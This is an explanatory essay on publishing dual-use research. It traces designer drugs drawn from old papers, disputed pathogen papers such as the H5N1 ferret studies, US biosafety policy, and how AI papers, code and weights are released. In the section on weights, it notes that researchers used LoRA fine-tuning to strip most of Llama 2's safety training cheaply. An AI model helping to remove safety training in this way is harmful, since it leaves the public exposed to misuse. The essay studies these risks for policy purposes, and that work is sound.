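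Openness helps most when experts can find a method's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers, was published by its designers so that others could attack it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. The attack affected no system in use, so the designers could revise or abandon the method with little disruption.

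Publishing flaws has worked well in software mainly for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave, that patches are quick and cheap to distribute. Disclosure deadlines also gave companies a reason to write them. Without these conditions, publishing a flaw can leave people worse off. For example, a company may never patch an old router it has stopped supporting, and the owner can then act on the warning only by buying a new one.

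## Published drug research and street drugs, 1990s to 2026

A software company can often repair a published flaw, but a chemist can do little if someone starts selling a new molecule they published as a drug. David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University in Indiana, discovered this in the late 1990s and described it in *Legal highs* (2011), an essay for *Nature*.

Between 1992 and 1997, Nichols's laboratory published three papers on the effects in rats of MTA, a relative of ecstasy. One suggested that MTA might treat depression, possibly better than existing drugs. The group also found that rats perceived MTA much as they did ecstasy. Somebody then made it into tablets called "flatliners". Nichols told Laura Sanders of *Science News* that he learned of this when a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew about the tablets and the deaths of a couple of users. By 2002, six deaths had been associated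 with MTA.

The papers on MTA also contained a warning. The drug makes nerve cells release serotonin and stops the body from breaking it down, and too much serotonin can kill. Nichols thought any knowledgeable person who read the papers carefully might have seen the danger. The sellers missed or ignored it, and their customers probably had not read the papers. Some of those who died had also taken other drugs, or had taken very large amounts of MTA, so the drug may not have been the only cause.

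Nichols inferred that the sellers had chosen MTA because of his rat experiments. More direct evidence that such people read his work came in October 2010, when the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed a European maker of "legal highs", drugs that shops could sell openly because no law yet covered them. The man said he searched the scientific literature for ideas and found Nichols's papers especially valuable. In most cases in this history, nobody who misused a paper has admitted it so openly.

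Nichols had never tested whether his molecules were safe for people, because his research didn't require it. He saw no real way to change how scientists publish. He once decided not to study or publish on a molecule he knew to be very toxic, though nobody can tell whether that saved anyone.

### Synthetic cannabinoids

The main intoxicating substance in cannabis acts on two receptors, proteins on the body's cells that respond to particular molecules. Its action on one of them produces the high. John Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University, wanted molecules that would act only on the other, which might make useful medicines. His group made hundreds of compounds and measured how strongly they bound to each receptor. The ones that bound strongly to the first receptor were no use for this purpose, but would appeal to drug sellers.

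An undergraduate in Huffman's laboratory made the synthetic cannabinoid JWH-018. BeyondTHC's *The inadvertent inventor of Spice* quotes Huffman as saying that its structure came out in 1997 or 1998, but Yeager's *How K2 and Other Synthetic Cannabinoids Got Their Start in the Lab* dates the paper to 2005. In 2008 JWH-018 turned up in Spice, a herbal mixture that people smoked as a legal substitute for cannabis. Howlett, Thomas and Huffman (2021), in *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*, acknowledge that the makers of Spice had free access to the scientific literature and patents.

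Huffman's research also showed that many kinds of molecule fit these receptors, so makers could easily find a new one whenever a government banned the last. Synthetic cannabinoids are often much stronger than cannabis. In Anchorage, Alaska, they accounted for a tenth of emergency call-outs between July 2015 and March 2016, and four people died, according to Andy Extance in *Chemistry World*. In Türkiye they were linked to 8 deaths in 2022 and 202 in 2024. Other laboratories and the makers themselves devised many of the later compounds, so Huffman can't be held responsible for all of these deaths.

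### Nitazenes

Chemists at Ciba, a Swiss drug company, first made the nitazenes in the late 1950s while looking for new painkillers. Nitazenes are opioids, like morphine and heroin, and some are stronger than fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. They relieved pain in animals but could stop a patient's breathing, and none became an approved medicine. A 1961 international treaty controlled two of them, etonitazene and clonitazene. According to *Old Drugs and New Challenges* (2023), nitazenes were then almost forgotten outside opioid research, where etonitazene was still useful.

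Recreational use of nitazenes killed 10 people in Moscow in 1998, and someone in Utah made a nitazene for personal use in 2003. Neither episode led to a lasting market. In 2019, isotonitazene, a close relative of Ciba's drugs, appeared in Europe, Canada and the United States.

Pereira, Quintas and Neng (2025), in *Nitazenes*, attribute the timing partly to bans on fentanyl. Drug laws had usually listed substances one by one, so a maker could alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result. In the late 2010s the United States and China banned fentanyl's whole chemical family, and illicit chemists went looking for other opioids in old pharmacology papers. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about nitazenes*, the British government's drug advisers also think Chinese chemists turned to new substances after the fentanyl controls. The explanation fits the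 dates, but it is an inference, with no witness as direct as the man who praised Nichols.

After isotonitazene came under international control in 2021, makers switched to other nitazenes. By February 2026 governments had reported 34 of them to the United Nations drugs office, and laboratories in at least 37 countries had found some, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026). Many buyers don't know what they are taking, because sellers pass nitazenes off as heroin or as prescription pills. European authorities seized 380 nitazene tablets in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024, as EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026) reports. (EUDA is the European Union's drugs agency.)

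Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026, *Temporal and geographical patterns of nitazene detections in drug samples and biospecimens*) counted 43 reports of nitazenes from forensic laboratories in the United States in 2019 and 1,905 in 2024. Nearly all the growth came before 2022. Positive results from a smaller set of samples taken from people's bodies kept rising, from 11 in 2019 to 113 in 2024. Almost all the positive samples also contained another drug, most often fentanyl.

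### Counting the deaths

The table combines figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), National Records of Scotland's *Drug-related deaths in Scotland, 2025* (2026) and EUDA's *Drug-induced deaths* (2026). The shares are only roughly comparable because the total for England and Wales includes poisonings with ordinary medicines.

| Place and year | Deaths involving nitazenes | All drug deaths | Share |
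|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2024 | 195 | 5,565 | 3.5% |
| England and Wales, 2025 | 150 | 5,519 | 2.7% |
| Scotland, 2025 | 247 | 1,133 | 22% |
| Estonia, 2024 | 43 | 97 | 44% |
| Latvia, 2024 | 36 | 77 | 47% |

The fall in deaths in England and Wales in 2025 may not be real. The ONS counts deaths in the year officials register them, usually after an inquest, and 63% of the people in the 2025 drug figures had died in an earlier year. The total for 2023 was only 52.

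All these figures are probably too low. Routine drug tests often miss nitazenes, which are present in the blood in tiny amounts, and many laboratories can't afford the equipment that would find them. In England and Wales, 22.5% of the death records for 2025 named no specific drug.

Nitazenes also break down in stored blood. Chen, Aldabergenov and colleagues (2026), in *Is nitazene-related mortality underestimated?*, gave nitazenes to 12 anaesthetised rats and tested their blood after delays like those in a real investigation. On average, only 14% of the drug was left. They also looked at drug deaths around Birmingham in 2023 in which nobody had detected a nitazene. There were 142, compared with the 107 expected from earlier years.

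King's College London's *UK's growing synthetic opioid problem* (2026) concludes that Britain may be failing to count up to a third of nitazene deaths. That is plausible, but the Birmingham figures can't establish it. They show a 33% excess of other drug deaths in one area, and nobody knows how many of the 35 extra people who died had taken a nitazene.

Death counts can also be too high, though by a smaller amount, because finding a nitazene in someone's blood does not prove that it killed them. Coroners thought the drug had contributed to the death in 256 of the 285 British cases that Chen and colleagues collected.

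### Would the sellers have managed without the papers?

Some sellers developed drugs without relying on published papers. Extance interviewed a drug developer known as Dr Zee, who had worked on a pest-control project in Israel involving cathinone, the stimulant in khat leaves. He altered the molecule, tried the results on himself and arrived at mephedrone, which spread quickly through Europe around 2008. A French journal had described mephedrone in 1929, but by his own account he reached it through cathinone. Without Nichols's papers, the sellers of MTA could have altered ecstasy in the same way and might well have sold a different untested relative of it, which could have been safer or more dangerous.

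A seller who knew only about fentanyl is less likely to have arrived at the nitazenes, because their chemical structure is quite different. Ciba had already done the slow work of making a series of compounds and testing them on animals, and its published results showed which ones were potent. Nichols and Fantegrossi, in *Emerging Designer Drugs*, write that making new research chemicals is not very hard for a competent chemist. The sellers' chemists therefore fell within Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, since they could make a drug once they knew about it, but few of them could have run a pharmaceutical company's research programme. A lack of tacit knowledge, which had stopped Aum Shinrikyo's biologists, was much less of an obstacle for them.

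Nitazenes would probably have been rare on the street without the old papers. But many of the people who died were already buying opioids or other dangerous drugs, so the number of deaths due to publication is roughly

(deaths involving nitazenes) − (deaths that whatever replaced them would have caused).

Nobody can observe the second number, but Scotland's death figures give some idea of it. In 2020, when nitazenes were still rare there, 1,339 people died from drug use, about 200 more than in 2025. So Scotland's drug problem could be at least as deadly without them. But deaths rose by 116 between 2024 and 2025, and nitazenes may be part of the reason.

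Another family of strong synthetic opioids, the orphines, has already appeared as a further substitute. UNODC has recorded more of them since China banned the nitazenes as a class in July 2025, but the ban can't be the only reason, because one orphine had been spreading since 2024. European countries reported 18 deaths linked to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. If nitazenes had never been published, sellers might have reached the orphines sooner. Publication probably had a large effect on which drugs people died from and a smaller one on how many people died. It still seems likely to have caused some additional deaths, because an error in mixing a very potent drug into a pill is more likely to be fatal.

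### Who else used the research

Forensic chemists need to know what a new drug is before they can test for it, and they used the same literature as the sellers to find out. American drug officials also telephoned Huffman to ask about JWH-018, and forensic laboratories asked Nichols for samples of compounds they suspected were on the street. In 2025 EUDA's network of laboratories introduced a kit of 14 nitazene and orphine samples to compare with seized drugs.

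Chemists could have identified many of these drugs without the old papers by working out their structures from seized samples, but routine laboratories often lack the time and equipment to do this. In July 2016 Roy Gerona, a clinical chemist in San Francisco, received blood and urine from people in Brooklyn who had been groaning and staring blankly after smoking a herbal product. He found nothing in them at first. Police then supplied some of the product, and his team identified the synthetic cannabinoid in it. They predicted what the body would turn it into and found that substance in all eight patients whose samples they had.

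Doctors depend less on the literature because naloxone, the standard opioid antidote, also works on nitazenes, although patients may need more of it. Doctors would give it to anyone with signs of an opioid overdose even if Ciba had never published. The difficulty is getting it to people in time. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that Tennessee had 92 nitazene deaths between 2019 and 2023, and that people received naloxone in only one in three of them.

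The research may also still lead to medicines. According to Howlett, Thomas and Huffman, Huffman's compounds helped persuade large drug companies that they could target the second cannabis receptor without the first, and several later tested possible painkillers in animals. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* (2026) describes a new nitazene that might treat both pain and opioid addiction. It stems partly from the same Ciba papers that the sellers of isotonitazene relied on.

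### Sixty years later

A careful editor in the 1950s could not have prevented the harm from nitazenes, because the papers by Ciba's chemists would have looked like a drug company's reports on promising painkillers. Fentanyl did not exist yet, so nobody could have foreseen that a ban on it would lead criminals to search old journals for substitutes. Nobody could have foreseen the internet either, which made those journals easy to search and let criminals sell to strangers abroad. Even a 50-year embargo on the papers would have ended about a decade before isotonitazene appeared as a street drug.

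The delay was shorter for MTA and JWH-018, but reviewers probably wouldn't have stopped those papers either. MTA looked like a possible antidepressant, and Huffman later called JWH-018 "just another somewhat potent research tool". Aum's chemists had also used decades-old knowledge, although the people who discovered sarin knew it was a poison.

Governments recognised the danger of etonitazene and clonitazene by 1961 but controlled only those two by name, which left related drugs legal in many countries until sellers began selling them. Banning the whole family would have covered those drugs too, but it would not have stopped sellers who were willing to break the law. Etonitazene had been under international control for more than 60 years when it contributed to 215 deaths in Scotland in 2025.

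Someone could search the old journals for similar drugs before sellers find them. Nichols and Fantegrossi tried to predict which kinds of drug would appear next, and warned that such predictions can't be reliable. Publishing a list of the drugs found would help forensic laboratories prepare, but it would also save sellers the search. Giving the details only to laboratories and drug agencies would reduce that risk, though anyone could still read the old papers.

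## Papers on dangerous pathogens, 2001 to 2026

The risk of misuse was plain from the start in the disputed papers on viruses and toxins published since 2001, unlike in Ciba's papers on painkillers. Scientists and officials argued about that risk before or soon after publication.

In early 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control wild mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government still thought it was safer to publish because, as Lewis and colleagues explain, it worried that another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could result.

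In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook, New York, reported making infectious poliovirus without a natural sample. This meant that people might be able to remake a virus even after its last stocks had been destroyed.

The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes two cases in 2005 in which the US government intervened before publication. The first paper was a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. A health official asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to hold it back, and the journal delayed it while representatives of the Academy and the government met. The Academy's council then published the accepted version with a commentary by the Academy's president.

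The second paper, published in *Science* that October, reported that American scientists had recreated the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The health department had asked a new panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review it before publication. The board approved publication but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* printed the paper without them. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to reject unclassified research, which was correct under Reagan's 1985 directive.

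### The H5N1 papers

By the end of 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. Most had caught it from birds, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between people. Two teams with American funding found that altered H5N1 viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

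In December the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists with a legitimate need would get those details through a separate arrangement, which did not yet exist.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion, but the halt lasted a year. In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu researchers and health officials, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

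The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. According to slides by Amy Patterson (2012), an NIH official, the teams had added data and clarified some findings. Fouchier's team now made clear that its virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, a less alarming result than many people had assumed. The members also heard a classified security briefing. They recommended publishing both papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which he did under protest, and *Science* published his paper in June.

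Supporters of redaction feared that the details would help a government, a group or a single scientist make a similar virus. Anthrax kills people who come into contact with the spores, but a new flu could spread around the world from one release, so they thought even a small chance of misuse was too much. They also thought redaction would lose little, because everyone would still learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Fouchier had already given that warning at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so redaction could protect only the method.

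Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses, and that scientists needed the details to check the work. They also doubted that the plan would work, because the government had no power to make anyone withhold the details. The National Academies report lists this as one reason the board changed its mind. American export rules were a further obstacle, since many of the laboratories monitoring H5N1 were in Asia and Egypt. A scientist might need a licence to share details cut from a paper with a foreigner, even one working in the United States, but needed none to share published details.

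*Nature* decided that year not to redact key findings or send them only to chosen readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later explained why to the National Academies. He asked who would hold the data, who would decide who could see them, and how a university could keep them confidential.

The reversal doesn't show which argument persuaded the board, because it was considering both new facts about the virus and the failure of a plan for sharing the details. Six members who had heard the same briefing still thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous to publish. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

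### A withheld sequence and a rebuilt virus

The next dispute came in 2013, when scientists at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin with no known antidote. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal published a commentary on that decision alongside the paper. By 2015 other tests had shown that existing antitoxins worked against the toxin, and the sequence was later released.

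Withholding the sequence was sensible given what the Californians knew. It turned out to protect people from very little, and in the meantime outside readers could not check how new the toxin was. The decision was easier than the one over H5N1 because the authors made it themselves and few laboratories urgently needed the sequence.

In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and a colleague reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature. A drug company had paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. *Science* had turned it down, and one of its editors told Evans that it offered too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of handling dual-use research. The paper then went to *PLOS ONE*, whose dual-use committee decided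 that the benefits outweighed the risks. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, because a paper can be published if only one journal accepts it.

### What became of the fears and the promises

No publicly known attack has used any of these papers. Al-Qaeda's biological project ended in 2001, when only the first of them had been published. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, and outsiders can't tell what the scientists in those programmes have read.

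A state with a good virology laboratory might not have needed the papers. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams reached similar results independently in the same year, and a Chinese team published related work in 2013, so such a state could probably have done the same within a few years. The papers would have been most useful to a smaller group with real training, and no such group is known to have tried to use them.

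The benefits are easier to trace, and they vary by paper. Scientists used the recreated 1918 virus to show that the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine protected mice against it, which made the virus less frightening. Wimmer's group went on to design weakened viruses as possible vaccines. The poliovirus paper also helped persuade companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. The horsepox work has contributed less so far. When mpox, another relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, health services used a vaccine that was not based on Evans's work.

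The real test of the H5N1 papers came in March 2024, when American officials announced that the virus was spreading among dairy cows. By the spring of 2025 it had reached more than 1,000 herds, and the authorities had confirmed 70 human cases, most of them mild, and one death.

Supporters of the research had promised that it would help surveillance, and it did to some extent. Government scientists compare new H5N1 sequences with a list of genetic changes linked to infection or spread in mammals, and the 2012 papers contributed to that list. In 2024 these comparisons helped them judge that the virus had not adapted to spread between people. But the effect of a genetic change can depend on the strain, so findings from one H5N1 virus may not fully apply to another.

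The list of mutations was of no use until someone took samples. Genetic evidence suggests the virus had been in cows for months before anyone noticed, and the first batch of sequences the US Department of Agriculture released lacked the exact dates and places researchers needed to track its spread. More testing would have helped more than better knowledge of mutations.

Nobody has shown that the papers brought the promised gains for vaccines, by making them either better or quicker to produce. American regulators had licensed an H5N1 vaccine in 2007, five years before the papers were published. Manufacturers update such vaccines by matching them to the surface of circulating strains, which doesn't require knowing which changes would let the virus spread through the air. The papers may, however, have strengthened the case for keeping a stockpile.

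### Accidents

Publication had nothing to do with the 1978 smallpox death in Birmingham or with other laboratory accidents. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004 the SARS virus infected workers at a Beijing laboratory, and the mother of one of the workers died.

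The American safety record with the most closely regulated germs and toxins looks fairly good. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 people had approval to work with them, and there were 11 laboratory infections, according to the National Academies report, with no deaths and no spread to anyone else. Most of the infections happened outside high-containment laboratories. But most of these germs don't spread easily between people, so the record is little evidence of how safe it is to work with a virus that does.

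In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby tried to estimate the danger from an easily spread flu virus, as

chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year = (chance that a worker catches the virus) × (chance that it then spreads widely).

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used American records to estimate a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year of an accidental infection. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year. Ron Fouchier replied that they had ignored his laboratory's special precautions, and that the real risk was negligible. The two estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and there have been too few such experiments to show which is right.

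Redacting the H5N1 papers would not have changed the risk of a laboratory escape, because the viruses would still have been in the freezers. The same reasoning applies to Covid-19, whose origin scientists still dispute. If it came from a laboratory, that would bear on which experiments to do and how safely, and only indirectly on what to publish.

### From papers to experiments

American policy has gradually moved the same way. In 2004 the Fink report, by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they began, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The committee pointed out that colleagues have often heard the results by the time a scientist submits a manuscript. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

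The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in response. In 2007 the board proposed a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The H5N1 dispute led the government to turn these ideas into rules.

| US policy | Research covered | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed germs and toxins | Funders could ask for voluntary cuts or, in extreme cases, classify the work |
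| January 2017 | Work with pathogens enhanced so that they might cause a pandemic | The same options |
| July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent, barred from federal funding | Editors "could consider" stricter review |

The government barely used its powers over publication. According to the National Academies, by 2017 no agency had reported asking for material to be removed from a paper under the 2012 policy. In April 2012 the government also rewrote the NSABB's charter so that the board no longer reviewed particular experiments.

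From February 2013, the health department reviewed proposals for experiments like Fouchier's before funding them, as Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. One condition for funding was that the scientists expected to share the results widely. Officials would decide first whether the results should be public, and would not fund the work if they thought not. In the 2011 dispute, that question had come up only after the work was done.

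Accidents pushed policy further in this direction. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government stopped funding some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, about half of which officials later exempted. It ended in December 2017 with new rules for funding decisions, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes came six years after the argument over H5N1 began. Imperiale and Casadevall had already observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

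There were good practical reasons for the change. The American government can refuse to pay for an experiment, but it can't easily stop a journal from printing unclassified work. Journals also matter less as gatekeepers now that a scientist can post a preprint in an afternoon. And a rule about experiments can prevent accidents as well as misuse. Its great disadvantage is that stopping an experiment also prevents any benefits the experiment would have had.

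The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the Biden administration combined the older rules and widened them, though less than many scientists had feared. A year later, when the new rules had barely taken effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to halt federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

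The replacement policy of 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026) bars federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A single independent board will review research that might come close to these outcomes. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding.

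The policy is much milder on publication. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks, and editors may add a security review. The policy counts an "information hazard" among the harms to consider in the grant application, rather than at publication.

Under these rules the government could hardly have funded the work on the 1918 virus or the H5N1 experiments. It could not have stopped the mousepox or horsepox work, because it did not fund either. Nobody could have refused the mousepox experiment in advance because of its result, since the researchers themselves did not expect it. A federally funded team that gets an unexpected result like that must now stop at once and tell the government within 24 hours, but by then it already has the knowledge, and someone must still decide whether to publish it.

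### Supporters and critics of the 2026 policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) welcomed the first explicit ban on research that he said could endanger American lives. Supporters also like that the policy covers more research. The 2012 rules covered only listed agents, so work on an unlisted virus could escape review however dangerous it was. The new rules apply according to what an experiment might produce, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

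The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are too broad for such heavy penalties. It also finds the line ambiguous between "dangerous" research, which is banned, and "potential" dangerous research, which scientists may do after review. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Some people who fight infections in hospitals agree. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, quotes one who thinks ending the funding "undermines our primary defense" and another who asks what gap the new board is meant to fill.

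Two people who liked the previous rules are unhappy with the new policy. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, gave the previous rules an A minus in 2024, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries more about obstructing useful research, was also largely positive. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

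Some evidence already supports the critics. American agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 under Trump's order, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an odd main target for a policy against engineered pandemics. The NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps the NIH projects paused until the agency sets its own detailed rules, which could still narrow the policy considerably.

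The NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules. In a draft from August 2026, the NIH (2026) proposes extending them from engineered genetic material to all biohazards and cutting paperwork for low-risk work. This addresses accidents more directly than a funding ban does, and it does not require anyone to predict what an experiment will find.

### Why reviewers so rarely objected

Even after the H5N1 dispute, journals rejected almost no papers on security grounds. Campbell told the National Academies that six papers at *Nature* needed a technical assessment in 2015 and 2016, and the journal rejected none of them as too risky. The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012 and in the end did not oppose publishing any of them. Funders also found few security concerns. Rappert reports that the Wellcome Trust flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both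 down because the science was not good enough.

Papers that need restriction may be very rare. In 2016 testimony, the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland cited the NSABB's record as evidence that they are. Most papers add a small step to what is already in print, so a reviewer who asks how much danger one paper adds will usually answer, correctly, that it adds little. But reviewers can reach the same answer for every paper in a series, even if the whole series would teach a reader something dangerous. To address this problem, Shevlane and Dafoe advised making decisions for a whole field rather than for each paper, but no journal has the authority to do so.

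The reviewers were also badly placed to see a danger. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who had served on the NSABB, told the National Academies that editors and referees lack the training to recognise dangerous research. They also rarely know anything about real adversaries, because that information is secret. Authors can explain the benefits of their own work in detail and with enthusiasm, so reviewers tend to give those benefits more weight than a vague harm.

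Timing also favoured publication. By the time a paper reaches a journal, somebody has paid for the work, the authors' careers depend on it, and they may have presented it at a conference. Reviewers who had doubts at that stage had no good compromise. The H5N1 case showed that redaction needed a system for sharing the withheld details, and none existed. Journals had to either publish everything or reject good science, so it isn't surprising that they published.

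These explanations are hard to separate because journals don't publish figures on the papers they change or reject for security reasons. No one can count the experiments scientists decided not to do, or the manuscripts they never submitted.

### AI-designed viruses and tiered access

Since 2025, researchers who use AI in biology have tried several ways of publishing some of their work and withholding the rest. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, posted a preprint about using AI models called Evo to design the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. Evo's developers had released the models openly but had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. This protection is limited because anyone with the skill can train an open model further on data from elsewhere.

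Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered system of defence before such abilities become more advanced. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational design of biological agents unless the work involves a country or institution on a restricted list. An interagency group is to monitor developments.

In October 2025, a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins in ways that the software for screening DNA orders sometimes missed. Before publishing, the team told the software's makers and the authorities, and helped write a patch over about ten months. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, comes from computer security. The patch caught most of the redesigned toxins but not all, so the team also used tiered access. Anyone can read the paper, but researchers who want the sensitive data and code must apply to IBBIS, a non-profit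 biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they want the material.

That answers most of Campbell's questions. An outside body holds the data and decides who may see them, and recipients sign an agreement on how to use them. Biologists had some experience with this, because the NIH has kept people's genetic data under controlled access since the 2000s to protect their privacy. But the Microsoft case was easier than H5N1, because a few software makers and specialists needed the details and they already had the patch, whereas flu laboratories all over the world wanted Fouchier's list of mutations.

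In early 2026, researchers proposed a similar system in *Science* for the data that train biological AI models. They would sort data by how much they could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, keep the vast majority open, and require vetting for access to the small share that poses the most risk. Someone would have to run such a system for a very long time. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to look after its files indefinitely, a reasonable precaution given the 60-year delay with nitazenes.

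## Artificial intelligence: papers, code and model weights, 2017 to 2026

The biologists who proposed vetting access to AI training data in 2026 joined an argument that AI developers had been having since 2019. Before then, most AI researchers published nearly everything. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google described the transformer, a neural network design that handles language well, in *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built its GPT language models on that design, and in 2022 its chatbot ChatGPT became a serious threat to Google's search business. Other groups were working on related ideas in 2017, so somebody would probably have found something like the transformer within a few years, but Google's paper let its rivals use the design sooner.

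### What a developer can release

An AI developer can publish an idea without the code, or the code without the trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each part helps different people, and the table extends their list.

| Released | Who gains most | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Skilled researchers who had nearly reached it | No |
| Full method | Laboratories with the staff and computers to repeat it | No |
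| Code | People who could not write it from the paper | Not once others have copied it |
| Training data | People who train models or check what went into them | Not once others have copied it |
| Weights | People who could not afford to train the model | Not once others have copied them |
| Paid access | Anyone with an account | Yes |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and unlike a paper, they can be used immediately. A chemist who reads about a nitazene still has to make it, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has a finished product. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of computing on specialised chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. People who download V3 don't have to spend that money, but they do need a computer to run it, and the largest models need several expensive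 chips.

People who have the weights can also change them. In 2021 Microsoft researchers published LoRA, a cheap way of adapting a model, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + (A × B).

LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weights fixed and learning a correction, which is the product of two small matrices, A and B. If a layer has 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. With A at 4,096 by 8 and B at 8 by 4,096, LoRA has to learn only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to stop a determined user.

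A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly change the model. It also sees its customers' requests, which gives both honest and dishonest customers a reason to prefer open weights.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

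*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse. OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research institutions under legal agreements. One of them, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies.

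The delay in releasing GPT-2 could not last much longer, because outsiders were catching up. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained a similar model and published it in August 2019, partly to show how easy it was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replication, but other researchers persuaded him not to. His restraint made no difference once the Brown students had published their model, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

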